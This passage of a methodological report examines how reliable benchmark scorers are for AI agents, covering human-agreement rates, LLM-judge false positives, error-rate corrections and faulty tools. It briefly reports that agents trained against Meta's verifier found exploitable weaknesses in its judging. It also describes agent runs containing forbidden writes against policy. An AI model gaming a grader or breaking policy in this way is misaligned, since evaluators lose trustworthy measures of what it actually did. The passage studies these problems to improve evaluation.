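Vaghasiya and colleagues also propose their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so they have an interest in finding faults in existing ones. After each turn, its scorer checks facts about the environment, such as whether a file exists or a database record has changed. A language model judges only qualities that these checks can't cover, such as how clearly the agent informed the user, and it can't overturn a failed check.

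Experts agreed with Tool-Veritas on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), and all 19 disagreements were false negatives. This agreement rate is good, but it isn't directly comparable with the audit's because the tasks and most of the models were different. The experts judged 365 of the 420 runs successful, so a scorer that passed every run would have agreed with them 86.9% of the time.

### Variation between repeated runs

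Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% (55 to 73 of the 95 tasks), with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each task had independently had a 69% chance of passing, the standard deviation would have been about 4.7 points. Either few tasks had a stable result, or something, such as an unavailable server, affected many tasks in the same run.

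The range mixes variation from the agent, which could act differently each time, with variation from the scorer, which could judge the same actions differently. For every evaluation, a language model writes a new list of key points from the task's description, then judges the run against that list in a second request, so two evaluations of the same run can apply different criteria. Measuring the scorer's variation alone would require scoring the same stored runs repeatedly.

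Im did this with another language-model judge. It read each of the 2,160 stored runs twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. This consistency did not make it accurate. The next table compares four scorers with the human labels for whether the agent handled the request correctly, weighted to represent all the runs:

| Scorer | Agreement | False positives, share of all runs | False negatives, share of all runs |
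|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench's own scorer | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Language-model judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| The same judge, given the policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Check for an expected or unexpected write | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |

The people marked about 43% of the runs incorrect, so the judge passed roughly 92% of those. The simple check in the last row tests only whether the agent changed the database when the task called for it. It treats a $40 refund and a $400 refund the same, but it still agreed with people more often than the judge did.

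Eleven of the reviewed runs contained a forbidden write, such as canceling a reservation against policy. τ²-bench's own scorer failed all 11, while the judge, a small 2025 model called GPT-4.1-mini, passed them all. The strongest judge that Im tested passed six of them. With the policy added to its instructions, it failed all 11, but also failed most of the runs that people considered correct. A better model helps, but after changing the model or its instructions, an evaluator still has to measure how often the judge passes incorrect runs and how often it fails correct ones.

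### Validation of Meta's verifier

*ARE* describes two tests of the verifier that compares an agent's write calls with a graph of reference calls. In the first, Meta altered reference runs in ways that should either preserve or change the verdict, much like the variations listed for the refund task. These altered runs are quick to test again after every code change.

Meta then ran agents with various models on Gaia2, and people labeled 450 of the runs with the verdict the verifier should give. For comparison, a language model received all the agent's actions and the same criteria and judged the whole run by itself:

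| Scorer | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Verifier with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Verifier with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Precision is the share of passed runs that were correct, and recall is the share of correct runs that passed. When Llama judged by itself, only about half of the runs it passed were correct. The rounded figures imply that about a third of the 450 runs were correct and that Llama alone passed roughly a third of the incorrect ones. In the verifier, Llama judged only the flexible arguments.

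Changing the model inside the verifier raised the false-negative rate from 5% to 11%. Meta wrote the instructions for Llama and used them unchanged with the other two models, so better instructions might reduce the difference.

The labels recorded the verdict the verifier should reach, which may not always be what a user would want. A reviewer applying the verifier's rules would, like the verifier, fail a harmless switch from the Chats app to the Messages app, so the agreement rate can't be used to detect rules that are too strict. Training agents against the verifier exposed weaknesses in its language-model judging that agents could exploit. Testing it on a fixed set of labeled runs might not have revealed them.

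### Separate error rates for code and JSON agents

Suppose a JSON agent and a code agent each complete 80 of 100 tasks. The scorer wrongly fails 5% of the JSON agent's successes and 20% of the code agent's, perhaps because the code agent makes extra lookups:

| | JSON agent | Code agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80 | 80 |
| Successes that the scorer fails | 4 | 16 |
| Score | 76 | 64 |

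The scorer alone creates a 12-point gap. It gave the right verdict on 180 of the 200 runs, so an audit that pooled all the runs would show 90% agreement without revealing the gap.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula. If an agent completes a share *p* of its tasks, and the scorer has a false-negative rate *β* and a false-positive rate *α* for that agent, the expected score is

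*s* = (1 − *β*)*p* + *α*(1 − *p*)

In the example *α* is zero. If the scorer also passed 10% of each agent's failures, both scores would rise by two points, to 78 and 66. Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

*p* = (*s* − *α*) / (1 − *α* − *β*)

This correction turns 76 and 64 back into 80 and 80 only if the error rates are accurate. If the audit had estimated the code agent's false-negative rate at 15% instead of 20%, the agent's corrected score would be about 75. An audit would need roughly 75 correct runs from each agent just to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level.

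Crayton applied these ideas to a scorer that checked whether language models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six types of prompt. There were only 48 responses per prompt type, so chance could explain the differences. The labels also came from another language model instead of people. Correcting one comparison between prompts gave a difference of 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful.

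Labeling matched cases worked better. On 300 pairs of responses, the scorer's results differed by 9.3 points between two prompts, whereas the language model's labels differed by 2.3. To apply this to agents, people can judge both agents' runs on the same tasks. The difference between the pass rates from their judgements then needs no correction for the scorer's errors, although the reviewers can make mistakes too.

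Scorers' error rates appear to vary between agents. In the Tool-Veritas results, experts found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 each completed 66 of 70 tasks. The benchmark credited Sonnet with all 66 but MiniMax with only 62, so it showed a lead that the experts did not find. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that one language-model judge accepted 4.7% to 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent. On the same tasks, judges tended to accept more of the stronger agents' failures, probably because those failures looked more like successes.

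These comparisons concern different models. No published study appears to report a scorer's error rates separately for code agents and JSON agents. Patel and colleagues applied the same matching rule to both kinds of agent but didn't check either set of verdicts against human judgments. The agents in Meta's validation made one JSON call per step, so the agreement of 0.98 may not hold for code agents. Reporting the rates separately would take little extra work. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), for example, hid the models' identities from reviewers and reported agreement for each system, 98% for its own model and 96% for the strongest rival.

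### Tracing errors and rescoring

After the reviewers have finished, the evaluator can reveal the verdicts and look for the cause of each disagreement:

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | The total includes canceled flights | Correct the value |
| Strict matching rule | "Miami, FL" fails because only "Miami, Florida" is listed | Accept equivalent values |
| Parser or recorder | The log leaves out a refund that happened | Reprocess the saved output, or run the task again |
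| Faulty tool | A tool reports a change it didn't make | Fix the tool and run the task again |
| Missing verdict | The run ends before scoring starts | Score the saved run, or mark it as missing |
| Broken task | The virtual machine has no battery | Rewrite or remove the task |
| Reviewer's mistake | The reviewer overlooked a policy | Correct the label and record the change |

Faulty tools are easy to miss because the calls in the log look correct. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compared 34 tools from four benchmarks with the tools' descriptions and confirmed seven defects. In a clinical benchmark, a tool returned a success message for each change the agent requested to a patient's record, although it never changed any records. The scorer counted that message as evidence of success.

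Missing verdicts may affect only one kind of agent. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) explains that many benchmarks start scoring when an agent or simulated user ends the conversation in a particular way. If the agent's software ends it differently, scoring may never start, and the benchmark usually records the missing verdict as a failure. This could happen to a code agent whose run stops after its program prints a result, if the benchmark starts scoring only after a closing message.

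An evaluator who corrects the reference calls or the matching rules usually only needs to rescore the stored runs, and should apply the correction to every agent. The evaluator should then read a sample of the runs whose verdicts changed, because a correction for false negatives can create false positives.

The repaired scorer needs a new sample of runs because the evaluator fitted it to the errors in the old one. *When Tools Silently Lie* froze the scorer's code before the labeling began and didn't use the labels to adjust it. In the example with scores of 76 and 64, suppose that 12 of the code agent's 16 false negatives came from extra lookups. Allowing those lookups would raise its score to 76, level with the JSON agent's, and the new sample would show whether the scorer's error rates for the two agents were now similar.
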